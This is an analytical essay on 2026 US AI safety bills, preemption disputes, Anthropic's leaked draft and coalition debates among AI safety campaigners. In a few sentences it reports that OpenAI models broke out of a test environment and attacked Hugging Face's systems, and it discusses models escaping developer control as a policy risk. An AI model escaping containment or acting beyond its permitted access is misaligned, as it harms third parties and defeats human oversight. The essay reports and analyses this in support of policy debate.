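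Bullock proposed what he called one-to-one preemption. Congress would override state laws on auditing, transparency and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, replace them with stronger federal rules on the same subjects, and leave other state laws in place. He predicted that if a revised text clearly did this, an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community and many child safety advocates would support it or stay neutral.

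Part of the dispute was over what the clause meant. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply to Bullock, warned that a deal is harder to make when the parties do not agree on what it offers. Clearer drafting could settle that part, but not whether states should keep the power to go further on catastrophic risk itself.

### The narrower bill

Seven weeks after the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of its sections on frontier AI. The bill put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. It also narrowed preemption to the catastrophic-risk subjects it covered, so states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. Co-sponsor Scott Peters, a California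 Democrat, had argued in 2022 that a privacy bill without preemption could not be bipartisan. He said he had backed the June draft so that Congress could develop a better bill from it.

Public Knowledge changed sides. In June it had warned that the preemption clause would stop states from passing even light transparency rules. It now called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, and the office of the bill's sponsor, Lori Trahan, publicised this in the press release *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. The group came back after the sponsors changed the clause, much as the Sierra Club did in Washington State once a carbon measure raised money for clean energy. The press release credits the sponsors' willingness to listen, but Public Knowledge had said in June that it wanted to help fix the text, so its return is not very surprising.

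Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in any jurisdiction, but also listed flaws. Lori Trahan's office published his comment with nine others in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. Several of the comments are more guarded than the title. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, called the bill "very much a step in the right direction" and said important issues remained. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. AVERI and Fathom, another organisation quoted, promote independent verification of AI companies, so the bill would have expanded their field. By September Trahan's office was saying that a broad coalition, including independent safety organisations, had "endorsed" the bill. This blurred the groups' positions, much as reporters had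 done over Washington's carbon tax.

ARI neither endorsed the bill nor opposed it outright. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* credited the sponsors with addressing some earlier concerns and with giving the government a way to halt the deployment of a model, then set out what was wrong:

- The bill would override state laws at once, although the federal audit system would take years to build.
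- The narrower clause might still reach laws that protect patients and consumers.
- The clause had no expiry date.
- Whistleblowers had no way to report violations.
- A company could decide for itself, by weighing costs and benefits, to release a high-risk model.

The third objection reflects a change in the trade. The June draft would have overridden many state laws for three years, while the July bill would override fewer of them permanently. This was a clear improvement for a group that mainly worried about child safety laws, but it could be a step back for one that expected states to pass much stronger catastrophic-risk laws by 2028. In the model, narrowing the clause lowered *f*, the chance that accepting rules out something better, for the first group and may have raised it for the second.

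ARI's caution therefore does not show that it would have objected to anything Trahan wrote. The disputed clause was smaller but still there. ARI also had reason to value state action highly because it expected states to act much faster than Congress. AVERI's proposal to delay preemption would have met its first objection, and a sponsor who only wanted one national rule in the end would have given up little.

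Bullock's prediction was fairly accurate in July, when one prominent opponent endorsed the narrower bill and several safety groups praised it. Strictly speaking, the safety organisations had hardly split. They disagreed about how much they wanted changed, and most did so politely.

### The September letter

The groups became more ambitious that summer because OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and employees of AI companies publicly warned of disaster. Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. According to Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, disagreements over how far to go were already straining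 the talks, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had posted her concerns on X. Cantwell had also refused to support the 2022 privacy bill because she thought its enforcement was weak.

On 16 September, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders with what they called the minimum they would expect of a federal framework. The letter, which ARI (2026) published, set three conditions: the government, not the companies, must write binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI; independent evaluations must be mandatory; and federal law must be a floor that states could add to. The signatories called whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots important, but did not make them conditions.

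ARI, Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and Public Knowledge all signed. Public Knowledge had endorsed the FRONTIER Act two months earlier, and Encode had also praised it, although the bill would have set a ceiling on catastrophic-risk law and so would not have met the third condition.

The two positions can be reconciled. The letter was addressed to the Senate, where the text was still open, and a group that will settle for a narrow ceiling has good reason to ask for a floor first. The summer had probably also raised the groups' estimates of what Congress would pass. In the model, a higher *p* makes a deal worth taking in July worth refusing in September, even though nobody's goals have changed. Or some signatories may have signed a list they mostly agreed with, as members of large coalitions often do. Which explanation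 is right will become clear only if the Senate offers the groups a strong bill with a narrow ceiling and they have to accept or reject it.

The letter nonetheless set out shared terms in public before there was a final text to dispute, whereas the tobacco groups of 1997 managed to agree on public terms only after a deal had been proposed. The letter also included the most contentious clause, unlike the list from ENACT, the moderate tobacco coalition, which left out liability because its allies could not agree on it.

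The same day, ten House members urged their leaders to act immediately on bipartisan AI bills, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), an announcement from Lori Trahan's office. Obernolte signed, and so did Lieu and Foushee, who had rejected his draft in June and agreed with him on the urgency but not on the text.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Many safety advocates had regarded Anthropic, which makes some of the most capable AI models, as something like an ally because it had backed SB 53 and helped finance the political groups that want AI safeguards.

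The draft would have let the federal government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have needed an order from a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The court would have owed no deference to the department or to the independent evaluators, and would have had to weigh the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

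The evaluators were the critics' other main target. They would have registered with the Commerce Department, and an AI company could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. But the draft set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Bullock complained, as he had about Illinois's law, that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. Illinois can amend its law, but Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that Anthropic's draft would have overridden state rules on the subject and barred the Commerce Department from ever setting standards, so only Congress could have strengthened the system.

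That makes it a tighter lock-in clause than the FRONTIER Act's, although both overrode similar state laws. A permanent ceiling does less damage if a federal agency can raise it. The privacy scholar Cameron Kerry had suggested a similar remedy for the 2022 privacy bill. The table compares the three texts.

| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
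|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Those on the catastrophic risks the bill covers, with no end date | Those on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Auditors | CAISI licenses them | Must meet federal standards | Certify themselves and register |
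| Stopping a dangerous model | No clear power | The government can halt deployment | The Commerce Department must win a court order |
| Charlie Bullock's view | Harmful on balance as written | The best AI safety bill yet, with flaws | Would produce weak audits |

Hashim did find that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. These provisions drew little attention compared with the rest of the draft.

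Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that weekend, and Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced much of the reply, with objections, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft turned proposals Anthropic had published months earlier into legislative text. He said it left out newer ones, such as those in an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, on pacing AI development, because the company was still working out whether they could become law. He also said that the harm thresholds came from existing California law, and that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. Finally, he said that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that did nothing to limit regulation, so a company that wanted a law had to address preemption.

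Peters made the last point in 2022, and it is probably correct about Congress. But it does not explain why the draft's federal standard was weak, since Cimino also said that Anthropic had insisted since 2024 on a very strong standard as a condition of overriding the states.

Both sides accepted that a court should have a say in blocking a model, but they disagreed about whether the model should stay in use while the court decides. Anthropic wanted the government to make its case first. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, wanted the government to take the model down and let the company challenge the order, because some AI accidents could not be undone. Cimino had compared the draft with occupational safety law, and Mowshowitz answered that under that law officials can get a restraining order without notifying the employer.

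Anthropic had some reason for its view, because its Fable 5 had been pulled from public use in June on grounds still in dispute. Mowshowitz and Hashim both read the draft as the work of a company more worried about arbitrary orders against itself than about weak enforcement against everyone. The terms fit that guess at motive, but they would also fit a sincere belief that officials will misuse the power. Either way, the law would restrict Anthropic's products, which gave it reasons to want these terms that Encode and ARI did not have. That makes its disagreement with them harder to call narrow. Anthropic's draft was arguably as far from the FRONTIER Act as from existing law, under which, Calvin argued, a court might find it easier to stop a model.

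Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised a revision making clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. On the other points, he said only that Anthropic would keep discussing the blocking rules and that it was probably time to revisit the thresholds. The leak had at least let critics object before any member of Congress introduced the text, when it was still easy to change.

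### After the midterms

Any bill this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, so a member would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will then control both chambers. In June, Lieu promised that his commission would give the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, a framework by the end of 2026 for use in a Democratic House. Cantwell, whose complaints had slowed the Senate talks, is in line to chair the Commerce Committee.

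This gives the groups that want a floor more reason to hold out than in the summer. But as with a privacy law, Democrats cannot pass a bill alone. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader who decided which bills the House took up in 2026, said he supported overriding "bad local policies". A Democratic majority can write a better first draft, but probably cannot avoid the trade.

Hashim wrote in October that stronger state laws were imminent. If legislatures pass them in the spring of 2027, each new law will add to what groups give up under a federal ceiling on state rules that they helped to win. The federal text that Encode and Public Knowledge welcomed in July 2026 could by then offer their supporters in New York or California very little, just as the 2022 privacy bill would now offer very little to people in Maryland.

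## Should AI safety campaigns ally with people who have other concerns about AI?

AI safety groups argued over clauses in the federal bills. Outside Congress, people who agree that advanced AI is dangerous also argue over whether to campaign with those who worry mainly about jobs, children, art or bias, and over how drastic their demands should be.

### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Some of the angriest criticism came from researchers who were also trying to limit the harm AI does. They studied problems such as discrimination and the treatment of workers, and thought the letter distracted from harm that companies were already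 causing by focusing on speculative dangers.

*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) lists the complaints that AI "ethics" and "safety" researchers had about each other. The ethics researchers thought the safety researchers had more money and better access to governments, and dismissed other people's expertise. Companies had fired some ethics researchers for raising problems, and often the same companies now invested heavily in safety. Safety researchers complained that their critics ridiculed them, calling their fears pseudo-religious and language models "spicy autocorrect".

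The largest real difference was over how likely people are to lose control of AI. Safety researchers generally thought that developers would eventually be able to build agents nobody could control, while ethics researchers thought the chance of this was negligible for the foreseeable future. Many of their other disagreements, over urgency, funding and regulation, followed from this one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The incident doesn't show that AI could end humanity, but it weakens the ethics researchers' view that loss of control is a negligible risk.

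Both sides thought that technology companies rarely took responsibility seriously, and both blamed competitive pressure and weak accountability. Some ethics researchers also wanted the safety side to acknowledge that talk of extinction helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful to investors and recruits. That seems easy to concede, since it doesn't require thinking extinction any less likely.

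Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, propose five ways to reduce the hostility:

- Institutions can give different teams responsibility for different concerns.
- Researchers from different backgrounds can work on projects together.
- They can test disputed claims by experiment where possible.
- People can say publicly when they agree with the other side, which makes them "surprising validators".
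- Companies can let the public help decide how AI systems behave.

Most of these proposals are meant to build trust, which should help when people misjudge one another. But two groups can trust each other completely and still want different laws.

### One demand or a long list

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to ban *superintelligence*, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Some people urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, arguing that "no AI" is a simpler message. They declined in *Keep the Coalition Large*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want people who disagree about AI art, drones and AI in schools to work together on banning superintelligence.

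Their model is the Cold War. Western and Eastern governments each considered the other a terrible threat, but they treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat, so they could set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agree on treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not object to working with artists or unions, and they encourage people to campaign on other AI issues, but they object to making agreement on those issues a condition of joining a campaign. Suppose everyone in a group wants a ban on superintelligence, and 80% of them support each of five other demands. If their views on the five are unrelated, only about 33% (0.8 multiplied by itself five times) support the whole list. This probably overstates how many supporters the group would lose, because opinions about AI tend to be correlated and people often sign lists they mostly agree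 with.

Some long lists of demands have attracted many organisations. Endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include PauseAI (which campaigns for a global pause), the Future of Life Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Another endorser, the campaign group Ekō, collects signatures for Stop the Race to Replace's *Say No To Reckless AI*. Its first heading alone covers seven demands, of which the third is a ban on superintelligence. The others include an off-switch for powerful systems and honest claims about what those systems can do.

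These demands are less divisive than a ban on AI art would be, which may be why the lists have not driven unions or churches away. Endorsing principles also requires very little of an organisation. Nobody has yet asked these groups to give up one demand to get another. Allies in tobacco control and privacy fell out when they faced that choice.

A campaign can also take on many issues and still reach a narrow part of the public. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, planned for 20 October 2026, included two groups concerned with AI risk, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, as well as National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE. A conservative who fears superintelligence might hesitate to join a walkout with these partners, even if he wants to freeze AI.

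The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, gives many reasons for one demand. The website of its campaign, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, mentions scams, deepfakes, children and artists who have to compete with copies of themselves. But supporters sign only a short statement calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. They can sign for any reason they like, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

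### When allies mean different things

Some AI safety advocates worry about *conflationary alliances*, in which people unite around a term that they understand differently. A nurse may take "human control" to mean that a person decides on a patient's treatment, while a safety researcher may take it to mean that a superintelligence cannot seize power.

Advocates who distrust broad alliances say their main problem is getting people to understand what AI companies are trying to build. Listeners tend to picture a better chatbot, and talk of present harms reinforces that picture. These advocates would be more enthusiastic about a broad coalition if good policies were ready and only lacked votes. But they think drastic policies are necessary, such as limiting how many AI chips a private individual may own, and they don't expect legislators to pass such laws without understanding why.

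The allies may also need different laws. A limit on the largest language models does nothing for an artist who has lost work to image generators, and a ban on image generators does little to prevent extinction. PauseAI (2024) supports a ban on training AI on copyrighted material, both to help with copyright and to slow progress towards superintelligence. Critics within the safety community answer that large companies can buy licences, while small independent research groups depend on open data. A measure that appeals to both artists and safety advocates could therefore leave the biggest companies with fewer rivals.

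Supporters of broad alliances reply that safety advocates have too little influence to win alone, so even a coalition that spends much of its effort on other things might achieve more. They also think a pause would attract more allies than most safety policies. Few people outside the field care about a registry of chips or security standards for a model's files, but many people with other complaints about AI would see a pause as a win.

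PauseAI's experience gives this argument some support. It marched through London in February 2026 with groups that focus on present harms, and its organisers reported that people who had come because of those harms ended up supporting a pause as well. But these people were already willing to march against AI companies, so their support is weak evidence of how the wider public would respond.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, recommends that safety advocates ally with technology optimists instead. In *A Coalition For The Future*, he fears that politics will absorb safety advocates into a general pro-regulation coalition. He would rather they accepted an override of state AI laws in exchange for federal safety rules. He blames the distrust between the two sides partly on "the narcissism of small differences", a phrase close to Freud's.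 But many of these optimists want very little regulation, so their disagreement with safety advocates may not be small. When Congress proposed such a trade in June 2026, several safety groups opposed it.

### Three different demands

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The Statement doesn't explain who would judge whether both conditions are met or how close to superintelligence a company could go.

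PauseAI's much more detailed proposal would have all members of the United Nations sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or seemed likely to be more capable. Inspectors could find violations by, for example, tracking chips and monitoring energy use. PauseAI accepts that the safety problem may be unsolvable, in which case the pause would never end.

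In "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development here means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

| | PauseAI's proposal (2024 version) | Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Pacing the Frontier (2026) |
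|---|---|---|---|
| Main demand | A treaty that pauses training above GPT-4's level | A ban on developing superintelligence | Tools for pacing automated AI development |
| Effect on companies now | Stops new leading models unless their safety can be guaranteed | Bars work on superintelligence, with no threshold below it | None |
| When restrictions end | When developers can guarantee safety, which may be never | When scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Proposes no restrictions |
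| Who should act | All UN members, with individual countries starting at once | Not specified | The US government, with other countries |

A person can consistently support all three. A treaty like PauseAI's would need ways to detect secret training of forbidden models, and the tools the employees asked for could include them. In the accept-or-refuse model, the petition threatens a stronger measure only if governments treat preparing for a slowdown as a substitute for slowing down.

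The available records show some overlap between the campaigns, mainly among organisations. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the Statement, both endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. Encode helped organise the employees' petition, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate alongside the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the Statement. Most of the petition's signers came from those four companies, so some people may have signed both. Bengio and Hinton, two of the Statement's best-known signers, could not have signed the petition because it was meant for company employees.

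### How large a demand can attract support?

People who want a large demand argue that moderation gains little, citing the veto of California's fairly modest SB 1047, though the weaker SB 53 did become law. PauseAI's leaders chose a pause partly because they think a movement needs one clear demand that people can repeat. They describe the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and say they would back a better way if one appeared.

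Critics among safety advocates answer that an immediate pause is politically unrealistic and makes sense only to people who think extinction very likely. Defenders of a pause reply that even a 10% chance of building human-level AI within five years, multiplied by a 10% chance that it kills everyone, gives a 1% chance of extinction, a risk no regulator would let an airline or drug company take. Their opponents object that aviation and drug regulators rely on accident records and trials, while this 1% is the product of two guesses. The objection to the exact number is fair, but the lack of a record is also part of what makes AI risky.

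Signature counts roughly indicate how much support each demand can attract. The Statement, which called for a prohibition, had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 that Ekō collected. That is more than twice the total for the 2023 letter, which asked for a six-month pause, even though a prohibition sounds harsher. The Center for AI Safety described the Statement's signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety (*AI Safety Newsletter 65*).

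The petition drew far fewer signers, but they work at the companies it concerns. A list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signers on the first day, 533 of them from Anthropic. By early August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026), including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces figures showing that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The staff numbers came from LinkedIn and probably include sales and office workers, so the share among researchers may be higher.

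PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause. Such polls count people who want to protect their jobs the same as people who fear extinction. The results therefore support campaigning for a pause with people who have other concerns, but they don't show that these people share the safety movement's main fear. Far fewer people take part in protests. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026) reports that about 90 people attended a rally in Berlin on 1 November 2026, although the group had 15 local branches and 153 professors supported its appeal. Hundreds marched in London later that month (Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*).

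### What the campaigns said about each other

Soares went through the petition clause by clause and called it "softpedaling", though he was glad it existed. He objected most to the phrase "To realize AI's potential", which he thought presented a technology that might kill everyone as a good thing needing a little care. He also thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests and hack companies, while many signers meant machines that could replace humanity. He wanted the petition to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

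Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it. He preferred Soares's sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. The organisers asked only for preparation, chose "pace" over "pause" and left out extinction, so people who disagreed about the danger and the timing could still sign. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the result.

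Some signers were just as critical of more demanding campaigns. Vie McCoy of OpenAI called the petition the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable" and promised to fight a permanent pause. Leicht called the 2025 Statement "divisive" and thought it had confirmed many observers' worst fears about the safety movement. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* criticised PauseAI's treaty more mildly, saying that many people do not find it politically palatable. One reason it gave was that the missing pieces of human-level AI might take a long time to find. That reason is weaker now that the petition's signers expect AI research to be automated soon.

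MIRI rejected the petition's approach in the notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, its draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*. It advised against only keeping open the option to shut down AI research later, because it thinks the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. But its researchers are also working on proposals for keeping that option open. Soares also welcomed the petition, so this dispute was not a split.

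### Agreement without silence

After Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, some researchers who thought AI was dangerous but found the book too certain complained of pressure to discuss only their points of agreement with it. They thought this was unequal because Yudkowsky and Soares could state their whole view, including a title that predicts everyone's death, while people with milder views had to keep their doubts to themselves.

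The book's supporters replied that nobody should have to keep quiet. They worried that if an expert says "I disagree" when the disagreement is only about whether some technical plan might work, the public may think the expert approves of the race to build superintelligence. They asked experts to make that distinction clear. One comparison in the discussion was the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States and China stated their separate positions as well as what they agreed on.

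The reply is reasonable, but it leaves most of the explaining to the moderates unless the other side does some too. Soares did some in his criticism of the petition, where he wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or over 90%. Readers can learn from that sentence that he is worried and that many experts are less worried.

The petition's terms were instead worse for people who fear extinction, who had to sign a text that did not mention it. But signers could add their own comments on the petition's website, and 70 of the first 1,134 did. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called building things smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal". Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly, but that a planned attempt would be better than a sudden one in a crisis.

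The signers' views on slowing AI development vary more than Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network suggested. Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, told Fortune that they "don't want a pause". David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace of development was not yet dangerous. If the US government ever proposes a limit, they may well disagree about whether it should take effect.
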